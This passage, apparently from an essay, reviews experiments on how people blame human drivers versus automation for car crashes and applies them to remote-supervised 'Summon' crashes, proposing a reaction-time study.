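Jurors, insurers and neighbours may not draw that distinction. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

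A typical Summon crash looks like the second case, because the car misses something and the supervisor then fails to stop it. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automation, and suggested that safety standards should come from regulators.

Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for a driver who has little chance to react. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most.

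In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), however, Liu and Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did. This is compatible with the finding of Awad and colleagues, since Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause. People may judge a machine more harshly when it fails alone than when a careless human is also to blame.

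All three experiments concerned people in cars. Participants might blame a supervisor outside the car less, because they had only a phone, or more, because they got out and let the car drive itself. Researchers could test this by describing the same Summon crash to different groups and changing only the time the supervisor had to react, from a fifth of a second to five seconds. If the blame hardly changed, a supervisor's lawyer could not rely on jurors to work out that nobody could have let go in time, and would need to show them the calculation.
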